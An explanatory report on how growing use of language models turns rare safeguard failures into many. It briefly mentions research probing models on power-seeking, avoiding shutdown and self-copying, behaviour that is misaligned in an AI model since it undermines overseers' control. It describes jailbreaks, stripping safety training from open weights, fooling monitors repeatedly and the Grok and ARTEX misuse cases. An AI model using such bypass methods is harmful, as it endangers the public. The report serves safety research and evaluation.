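# Does wider use of language models make weak safeguards more dangerous?

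## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run these models on their own machines. People use them through chatbots, and other firms build them into their own software through programming interfaces, or APIs. Knowledge of chemistry or network security that helps a student can also help someone who wants to hurt people, so developers add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from helping with harm.

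Calls for stronger safeguards on language models often rest on an argument about scale. The argument is that people can get past the safeguards, more people and programs use the models every month, and so the harm from each weakness grows. It depends on several separate claims, some of which have much better support than others.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Most large companies add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) builds its defences around classifiers that read only the request, because they add very little delay and let the user watch the answer appear as the model writes it. Other techniques, such as the circuit breakers described in AI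 Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), track the model's internal activity and cut off an answer when patterns linked to harmful output appear.

Other safeguards apply to users and their accounts. A company can monitor conversations after the fact, ban users who seek dangerous help, and require proof of identity for riskier functions. These safeguards can work even if they don't stop the first harmful answer. If an attacker needs hundreds of answers, one flagged conversation may be enough to end the project.

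All the account measures and most of the others depend on the company keeping the model on its own machines. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer can then no longer enforce anything. According to AI Frontiers, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for $200 soon after their release in 2023, leaving the models' general abilities intact.

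A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and robustness is how well the safeguards hold against deliberate attempts to get past them. A narrow jailbreak works for one question or topic, and the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's public contest of February 2025 produced both kinds. The company protected its model with a set of classifiers and invited people to get through eight levels of forbidden questions. AI Frontiers reports that after five days four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

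The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters for an argument about scale. A narrow jailbreak gets the user an answer, while a universal one comes closer to giving them an assistant for a whole project. A universal jailbreak is also more useful to other people. One skilled person can find it and post it, and thousands of unskilled people can then use it until the company notices and fixes the flaw.

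Companies employ or reward people, called red teams, to find such holes before attackers do. The main drawback of tighter safeguards is false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. AI Frontiers reports that an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused many legitimate requests and added about 20 percent to computing costs, and that later versions did much better on both counts. One of the article's writers co-founded Gray Swan, a security company whose own models did best in a contest that the company ran and the article praises.

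### People, requests and agents

Deployment scale means how much use a model gets. Possible measures include the number of users, requests, running agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) and connected systems. These numbers have grown at very different rates.

Companies announce the number of people using their models more often than any other count. OpenAI said at the end of July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By 30 September it claimed more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). The figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers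 as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

Google's Gemini app passed a billion users in October. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this was 54 percent more than a year before. Google counts people who open the app at least once a month, while OpenAI counts by the week, so their totals are not directly comparable, and adding them would count many people twice. Many people also encounter language models without opening a chatbot. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the monthly audience for the AI summaries in Google's search results at more than 2.5 billion.

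Requests have grown faster than the number of users. According to Pichai's figures, monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 400 million to over 900 million in the year to May 2026, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user was sending roughly three times as many requests. OpenAI's users also send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), so requests could keep rising for some time even if nobody new joined.

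Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's query volume (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to ChatGPT's size.

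Another measure of use is the number of tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute from customers using its models through the API. A year later, the figure was nearly 32 billion.

| What the company counted | Earlier | Later | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users per week | over 900 million (February 2026) | about 1.2 billion (December 2026) | about 1.3 times | Faisal |
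| Gemini app users per month | 400 million (May 2025) | over 900 million (May 2026) | over 2 times | Pichai |
| Gemini app requests per day | no figure (May 2025) | no figure (May 2026) | over 7 times | Pichai |
| Tokens per month, all Google services | about 480 trillion (May 2025) | over 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | nearly 7 times | Pichai |
| Tokens per minute, Google's API customers | 7 billion (October 2025) | nearly 32 billion (October 2026) | about 4.5 times | Google, Rijo |

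Agents are the hardest to count, and these company figures do not include how many are running. OpenAI's nearest figures count users and businesses instead. It has more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for office work and programming, and 2.5 million business customers, IT之家 reports. One person may run a dozen agents, and each agent may send a model hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Some agents also run without waiting for a user to prompt them. OpenAI has released an always-on agent called Dots to paying users, and Google's Gemini Spark runs around the clock on Google's servers.

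Token counts can rise without any increase in the number of public users. The AI developer tools used by Google's own engineers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May, according to Pichai. An estimate of misuse based on token counts would have to exclude this kind of growth. It would also need the number of users who want to do harm, which the companies do not announce.

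### Where the argument came from

In the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users traded jailbreaks openly online. OpenAI fixed many of them, but new variants kept appearing. Researchers soon linked the problem to the spread of the technology. Kai Greshake and colleagues observed at the start of a 2023 paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, that developers were building language models into more and more applications, and they showed how outsiders could hijack those applications. That July, Andy Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could find jailbreaks automatically and that many of them worked on several companies' models. They thought publishing the attack did little immediate harm because other jailbreaks were already circulating, but they expected the risks to grow as more people adopted the models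 and as models began to act on their own.

A debate on an online forum in 2023 and 2024 was the first serious challenge to this reasoning. One side held that progress in robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. The other replied that a company could probably manage with the robustness it already had if it monitored its users closely. This reply rested on a guess that an attacker without expert training would need a great deal of advice to make a biological weapon, perhaps hundreds of exchanges with the model. If monitoring catches each dangerous request only 5 percent of the time and the attacker needs 100 of them, the chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. The company would therefore catch the attacker about 99.4 percent of the time.

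That calculation assumes each request has an independent chance of being caught, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Someone who finds a way to fool the monitor may fool it a hundred times in a row. The proposal tried to address this by keeping attackers from learning which attempts had failed until they were banned.

Its proponents also recognized that the risk grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people made the attempt, about one would get past the safeguards on average. They therefore proposed tightening the safeguards as attempts increased. Once investigators had more than three open cases of attempted weapon-building, the company would either shut down the service for biology questions or pay for enough human review to cut the failure rate fivefold.

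The other side objected that the monitors were AI systems too, so weak robustness would make the plan either miss more misuse or cost more. Employing people to read everything would cost between $6 and $19 a month for each subscriber who paid $20. By the end, both sides thought that simple monitoring might work fairly well and that better robustness would make it cheaper. Nobody had yet tested such a system in public.

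In November 2024 Peng and colleagues noted that attackers had broken even the best defences within hours of release, and proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each family of them. After seeing one example of each of six types of attack, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. The test assumed that the company can recognise a harmful answer after it has gone out. Attackers can therefore still use a jailbreak between its first success and the repair, and the harm done in that time depends on how many people are ready to use it. By April 2025 AI Frontiers had extended the worry about scale from chatbots to agents, predicting that the openings for attackers would "compound" as agents took over supply chains and energy grids.

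### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. People can bypass the safeguards on deployed models.
2. Use of the models is growing.
3. More use brings more successful bypasses.
4. A bypass gives attackers something that they could not easily get elsewhere.
5. Stronger safeguards would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

If the first four claims are true, weak safeguards become more dangerous over time. The fifth is a recommendation based on that conclusion, and a person could accept the other four and still reject it.

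Few people dispute the first premise, although people disagree about how much effort a bypass takes. The second follows from the companies' own figures. The third is weaker than it looks. The usual argument for it relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request, sent once, produces the unwanted behaviour. If that chance stays fixed while people send ten times as many requests of the same kind, unwanted answers also rise tenfold. But the mix of requests can change, since late adopters may be less harmful on average than the early enthusiasts. The chance can also fall, and wider use may help to lower it, because a company that sees more attacks has more examples to build a defence from.

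Most of the dispute concerns the fourth and fifth premises and depends on a few terms, which an example makes easier to follow. Suppose thieves in a town make 100 attempts a year to steal locked bicycles worth $500 each. With hacksaws, they succeed one time in five. The expected harm is the chance of each loss multiplied by its size, added up over all the attempts. Here it is $10,000 a year. Then a hardware shop opens and sells bolt cutters to anyone who asks. The thieves now succeed half the time, and the expected harm rises to $25,000 a year.

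Uplift is how much a tool increases a person's chance of causing harm, or the harm they cause. Here the bolt cutters raise each thief's chance of success by 30 percentage points. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from all sources, which is $25,000 here. Marginal risk is the part the shop adds compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline is the town without bolt cutters, the shop adds $15,000. If a rival was already selling the same cutters, the town loses just as many bicycles, but the shop adds almost nothing because the thieves would have gone to the rival.

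The fourth premise is about marginal risk, and much of the disagreement over it concerns whether to compare a model with a world without AI or with one where rival models are already available. The example also shows that wider use does not by itself increase harm. If the shop doubles its trade because gardeners have discovered it, no more bicycles disappear. But if the number of thieves doubles, the expected harm doubles to $50,000, and the harm added by the shop, compared with a town that has only hacksaws, rises from $15,000 to $30,000.

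To illustrate the fifth premise, the shop could ask every customer for identification. That might deter some thieves and send others to the rival, but it would also inconvenience every gardener. A language model's safeguards likewise affect all of its users, nearly all of whom mean no harm. If a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a sevenfold rise in harmless requests means seven times as many are wrongly blocked. Wider use therefore increases the harm from clumsy safeguards as well as weak ones.

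## How does a tiny failure rate become a large number of failures?

Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day and it gives a harmful answer to one in a million of them. That is 1,000 harmful answers a day on average. If the company tested the model on 1,000 requests of the same kind before releasing it, the chance that it saw no harmful answers is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000, or 99.9 percent.

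Such volumes are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. It also gives a smaller example, in which a million requests a day at the same one-in-a-million failure rate produce one harmful answer a day. That is an average, so some days would bring two or three harmful answers and others none, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent. With a billion requests a day, a day without a failure would practically never happen.

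### What a clean test rules out

We can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the m test requests are independent draws from the real mix, the chance that all m answers are harmless is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after m tests without a failure, the rate is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

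If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean three million failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure, and a person or a program has to judge every answer.

A company can run far fewer tests if it tests only dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and the safeguards fail on one in 100 of those, which again means one failure in a million requests overall. The company then needs only 300 dangerous requests without a failure to show that the safeguards fail on fewer than about one in 100. But this works only if the 300 resemble the dangerous requests users will send, including rare kinds that nobody at the company has thought of.

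### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., February 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, so it treats two refused jailbreak attempts the same even though one might work once in 200 tries and the other once in a billion. The method instead measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model fail, and uses the highest of these probabilities to make its predictions.

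They describe the risk of a deployment of n requests in three ways:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 percent.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each request once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

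The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is tiny. If each of 100,000 requests works once in 100,000 tries, no request crosses the 50 percent threshold, yet the aggregate risk is 63 percent. If one request works 90 percent of the time and the rest never do, both risks are 90 percent. A company could fix the second problem by blocking that one request, but this wouldn't fix the first, where the risk is spread evenly across all the requests.

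To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities crowded near zero. A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of about −2.2, 40 percent about 0.1, and 90 percent about 2.3.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. If so, at least among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They expect this type by analogy with the way models improve during training, so the assumption is justified only if it produces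 good forecasts.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 requests, the top score stands for roughly one request in 1,000 and the tenth highest for roughly one in 100. Call the slope of the line a, which is negative, and its intercept b. If Q is the score that one request in n exceeds, then:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last line with a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which later tested the method, gives the correct version. The wrong sign shifts every forecast up or down but does not change the slope.

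Undoing the double logarithm shows how risk grows with use. Since Q = −log(−log p), the forecast for the worst request is

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, 1/a is also negative, so −log p falls as a power of n. As −log p approaches zero, p approaches 1.

Suppose, for example, that a request at the edge of the riskiest 1 percent works once in 10,000 tries, and that the exponent is −0.25. For n = 100, −log p is 9.21. A million requests are 10,000 times as many, and 10,000 to the power of −0.25 is 0.1, so −log p drops to 0.921, a probability of about 40 percent.

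| Number of requests | Forecast success rate of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 19% |
| 1 million | 40% |
| 1 billion | 85% |

The example also shows the misprint. Here a is −4 and b is about −13.5. With the wrong sign, the formula gives a success rate of about 99 percent at the edge of the riskiest 1 percent, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the line started from.

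As the number of requests grows past a million, the number of high-risk ones keeps rising, although the riskiest cannot get much worse because its probability of producing a harmful answer cannot exceed 1. A million requests would include about one that produces a harmful answer at least 40 percent of the time, and a billion would include about 1,000. If the same line holds throughout the riskiest 1 percent, sending each of a million requests once would produce about 33 harmful answers, three-quarters of them from the riskiest 1,000 requests. A test that sent only 1,000 requests, once each, would find no harmful answers 97 percent of the time.

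Small errors in the slope change the forecast greatly. With an exponent of −0.15, the worst of a million requests would work 10 percent of the time, and with −0.35, 69 percent. The ten points that determine the slope cover only a factor of ten in rarity, and the forecast extends the line far beyond them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then split the requests into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

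In most of these experiments, a "failure" meant that the model produced one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. Software can calculate the chance that a model will produce a given sentence directly, without sampling thousands of answers, so it was practical to check forecasts against the true values. However, a model can reveal the same information in many other words.

The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and estimates the maximum from that curve. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

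| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method clearly performed best, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. If the 72 percent and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A company with a single forecast would not know whether it was one of these large misses.

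The direction of the errors was more encouraging. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the straight-line method produced them only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure of failure. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and used the key word to check whether useful instructions appeared anywhere in the answer. For these shorter-range forecasts, which covered up to 10,000 requests, the average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no request in the evaluation set worked more than half the time, but at least one in the deployment set did. The forecast correctly warned of this in 75 percent of those cases.

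The approach also applies when no one is attacking the model. In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

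None of these experiments came near a billion requests. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended that far. Checking this would be expensive, which is also why a forecast would be useful.

### Many answers to the same question

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request on another try. To measure how much a single try can miss, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark, to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each question, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Then they turned the randomness on and took 10,000 answers to each question.

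| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one false alarm on 63 percent of the questions. The low result for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer false alarms than that, unless it misjudges some models' answers more often than others'. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

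Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so researchers developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

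Because the researchers could measure small probabilities with little compute, they could also study how wording affects them. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of nearly every question, without asking it to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. Some paraphrases changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Of 100 questions put to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times each, 11 percent produced a harmful answer in the original wording and 61 percent in the riskiest paraphrase. Testing one wording of a question, however many times, is therefore a poor guide to what happens when millions of people ask it in their own words.

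Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the risk from new requests. If F is the share of test requests with a risk below some threshold, the chance that n new requests include at least one above it is 1 − F^n. When 99.9 percent of requests are below the threshold, 1,000 new ones have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above it. The predictions fitted well, but the researchers had split the paraphrases at random, so almost every question had versions on both sides of the split. The test therefore showed that the method can handle new wordings, which is easier than handling new questions.

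### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum gave the straight-line method a harder test in May 2026. They used 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the chance that each of eleven open-weight models would begin its answer with an offensive word. They used 44 test prompts to forecast the worst case in larger sets.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where the forecast was least accurate, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

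These factors probably overstate the usual error, because they come from the worst size for each model and because 44 prompts are fewer than half of the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used. An offensive first word is also very different from a weapon recipe. But larger test sets also gave inaccurate forecasts. In a separate analysis of a similar score for their smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast for a deployment ten times as large as the test set was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Because the forecasts erred in both directions, a developer could not correct them by adding a fixed safety margin.

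Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation among the few highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. A tail that bends away from the straight line can make it too high or too low. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of request that the test happens to miss, because the forecast is then too low and nothing in the test data reveals the error.

In one demonstration, a model plays a game in which it has to keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of the attempts to extract the password were attacks that software had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 attempts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 attempts usually contained at least one. Fitting a line to the results of ordinary attempts cannot predict the results of optimised ones.

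The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 14 in a simple navigation task, and it also made the worst failures less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training cut the error by a factor of about 3. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the approach would work on the models that a billion people use.

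Other researchers are trying to measure rarer events directly and rely less on extrapolation. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that events too unlikely to see in testing will occur regularly in public use. By September, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, had estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Like Angell and colleagues, they sample from an altered model and correct for the alteration, but they change the model's parameters and don't need any initial examples of the rare event. On one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. They worked with two small models and chose events, such as the appearance of particular words, whose probabilities they could verify independently. It remains to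 be seen whether the technique can find a one-in-a-billion harmful answer from a large model.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in closed models by working in stages. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, then reaching the sixth level is a one-in-a-million event. Using as few as 200 evaluations, they applied this method to excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost money and are easy to measure. A mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The estimates changed substantially when they changed the prompt distribution.

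The choice of estimation method also depends on whether a company is more worried about overestimating or underestimating failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on very small models and found that the ranking could reverse depending on how errors were scored. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, but worse when both errors were penalized equally. They suggest that overestimating may be the safer choice for catastrophic failures.

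### What has to stay the same

Failures grow in proportion to requests only if the mix of requests stays the same. If a billion requests a day become two billion because schools start using the model for homework, the model still gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, so the overall failure rate halves. But a few thousand new attackers could double the number of failures without noticeably increasing traffic.

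Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a test set can closely resemble real traffic and still fail to protect a company. If the deployment is large enough, two mixes of requests can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures while their worst requests are arbitrarily far apart. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of requests and left changes in the mix to later work.

Their simulated attackers also wrote every request in advance. Real attackers read the refusal and try something else, and the paraphrasing experiment suggests how much they could gain from rewording alone. They can also send the same request again. A request that works on average once in 10,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of working at least once if a program sends it 10,000 times. A forecast based on fixed requests is therefore likely to be too low for a determined attacker, unless the company notices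 the repetition and bans the account. Companies also adapt, for instance with the rapid blocking that Peng and colleagues proposed, so the elicitation probabilities will change after the test. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would catch some of these changes.

Failures may also come in clusters, which changes what a company sees even if the average stays the same. An average of 1,000 harmful answers a day could mean about 1,000 every day, or 100,000 on the one day in a hundred when a universal jailbreak is circulating. A test on one of the other 99 days would miss the second pattern. The rule of three is also less reliable when test requests are related, because 1,000 variations on 20 ideas provide much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated requests.

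Finally, all these figures measure how often safeguards fail to stop an answer, rather than how many people are hurt. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce a particular sentence, and Angell and colleagues relied on an AI judge's opinion of a text. Some of the answers will be wrong or too vague to use, and some will go to people who already knew the information or were only curious. A thousand harmful answers a day could hurt no one or far more than a thousand people, depending on who receives them and what kind of harm they make possible.

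## Which harms grow with the number of users?

If a chatbot gains another 100 million users, few of them will want to hurt anyone, but some will turn to it in a mental health crisis. Bad advice to people in distress should therefore grow roughly in line with the number of users. Fraud, hacking and sexual images of real people depend more on the number of offenders and on how much of the work each can automate. An attack meant to kill thousands needs someone who wants to carry it out, and the 100 million new users may not include anyone who does.

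### Users in a mental health crisis

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one of these groups.

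If the shares have stayed the same since October 2025, growth in users during 2026 would have changed the weekly numbers as follows:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 900 million users (February 2026) | People, at 1.2 billion users (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 840,000 |
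| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

The shares may well have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that users bring a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time, so the average user may have more occasions to mention a crisis.

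Such rare conversations are also hard to count. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It flags about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. A slightly stricter or looser detector would give a very different total.

Even a perfect count of people in distress would not measure how many ChatGPT had harmed, because most would have been in distress anyway and a good answer may help them. The harm depends on how often the answers are bad, and this rate can fall faster than the number of users rises. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. After such a cut, the number of these conversations would have to grow almost threefold before the number of bad answers returned to its old level. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only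 about 1.3-fold between February and December 2026.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, and what counts as a bad answer is partly a matter of opinion. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. On conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, its automated grader rated 91 percent of the new model's answers about suicide and self-harm satisfactory, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Most everyday conversations are easier, so the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of how often the model fails in everyday use.

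NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of the people behind such figures. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case shows that a chatbot conversation can contain the only warning that someone is at risk, though it does not show that ChatGPT caused her death. A number of lawsuits over other mental health cases involving ChatGPT now form a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*.

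Safeguards that depend on people reading conversations are hard to expand as fast as the service grows. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up. Automatic warnings can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on one such failure in October.

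Harm to people in a crisis is the clearest example of harm that grows with the number of users, but it gives little support to the argument that wider use makes jailbreaks more dangerous. Someone in a crisis is usually not trying to defeat a safeguard. A model helps them by responding well to ordinary messages, including late in a long conversation, and a company could achieve this without making the model harder to jailbreak.

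### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025 the social network X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, its built-in chatbot. Users could have Grok undress the people or put them in sexual poses. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

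The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children, and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them depicted children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

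The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualized. Because the sample is so large, chance alone would move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. Classification mistakes or a different definition of "sexualized" could move it much further. The estimate for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

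The company gave X's existing users an easy tool, and many of them used it. X cannot have gained enough users in 11 days to explain any of the harm. Nobody needed a jailbreak, because the safeguard that should have stopped the images was missing or very weak. A platform's existing audience therefore determines how much damage a bad product decision can do in its first week. The same feature on a site with a thousandth of the users might have produced a few thousand images before someone switched it off.

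The totals do not show how many people made the images. Three million images could come from 30,000 people who made 100 each, in which case a daily limit and account bans would stop most of the abuse. If they came from 300,000 people who made ten each, the company would have to change what the tool can do.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Hackers have automated much more of their work than the people who made images with Grok did. On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that the attackers combined software designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials did not say how many attacks they had seen.

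The best-known of these tools is ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to carry out a break-in, from searching for weaknesses to stealing data. The FBI issued an alert about it in November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). According to the alert, criminals have used ARTEX since at least August. The alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and some break-ins in which the attackers gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target.

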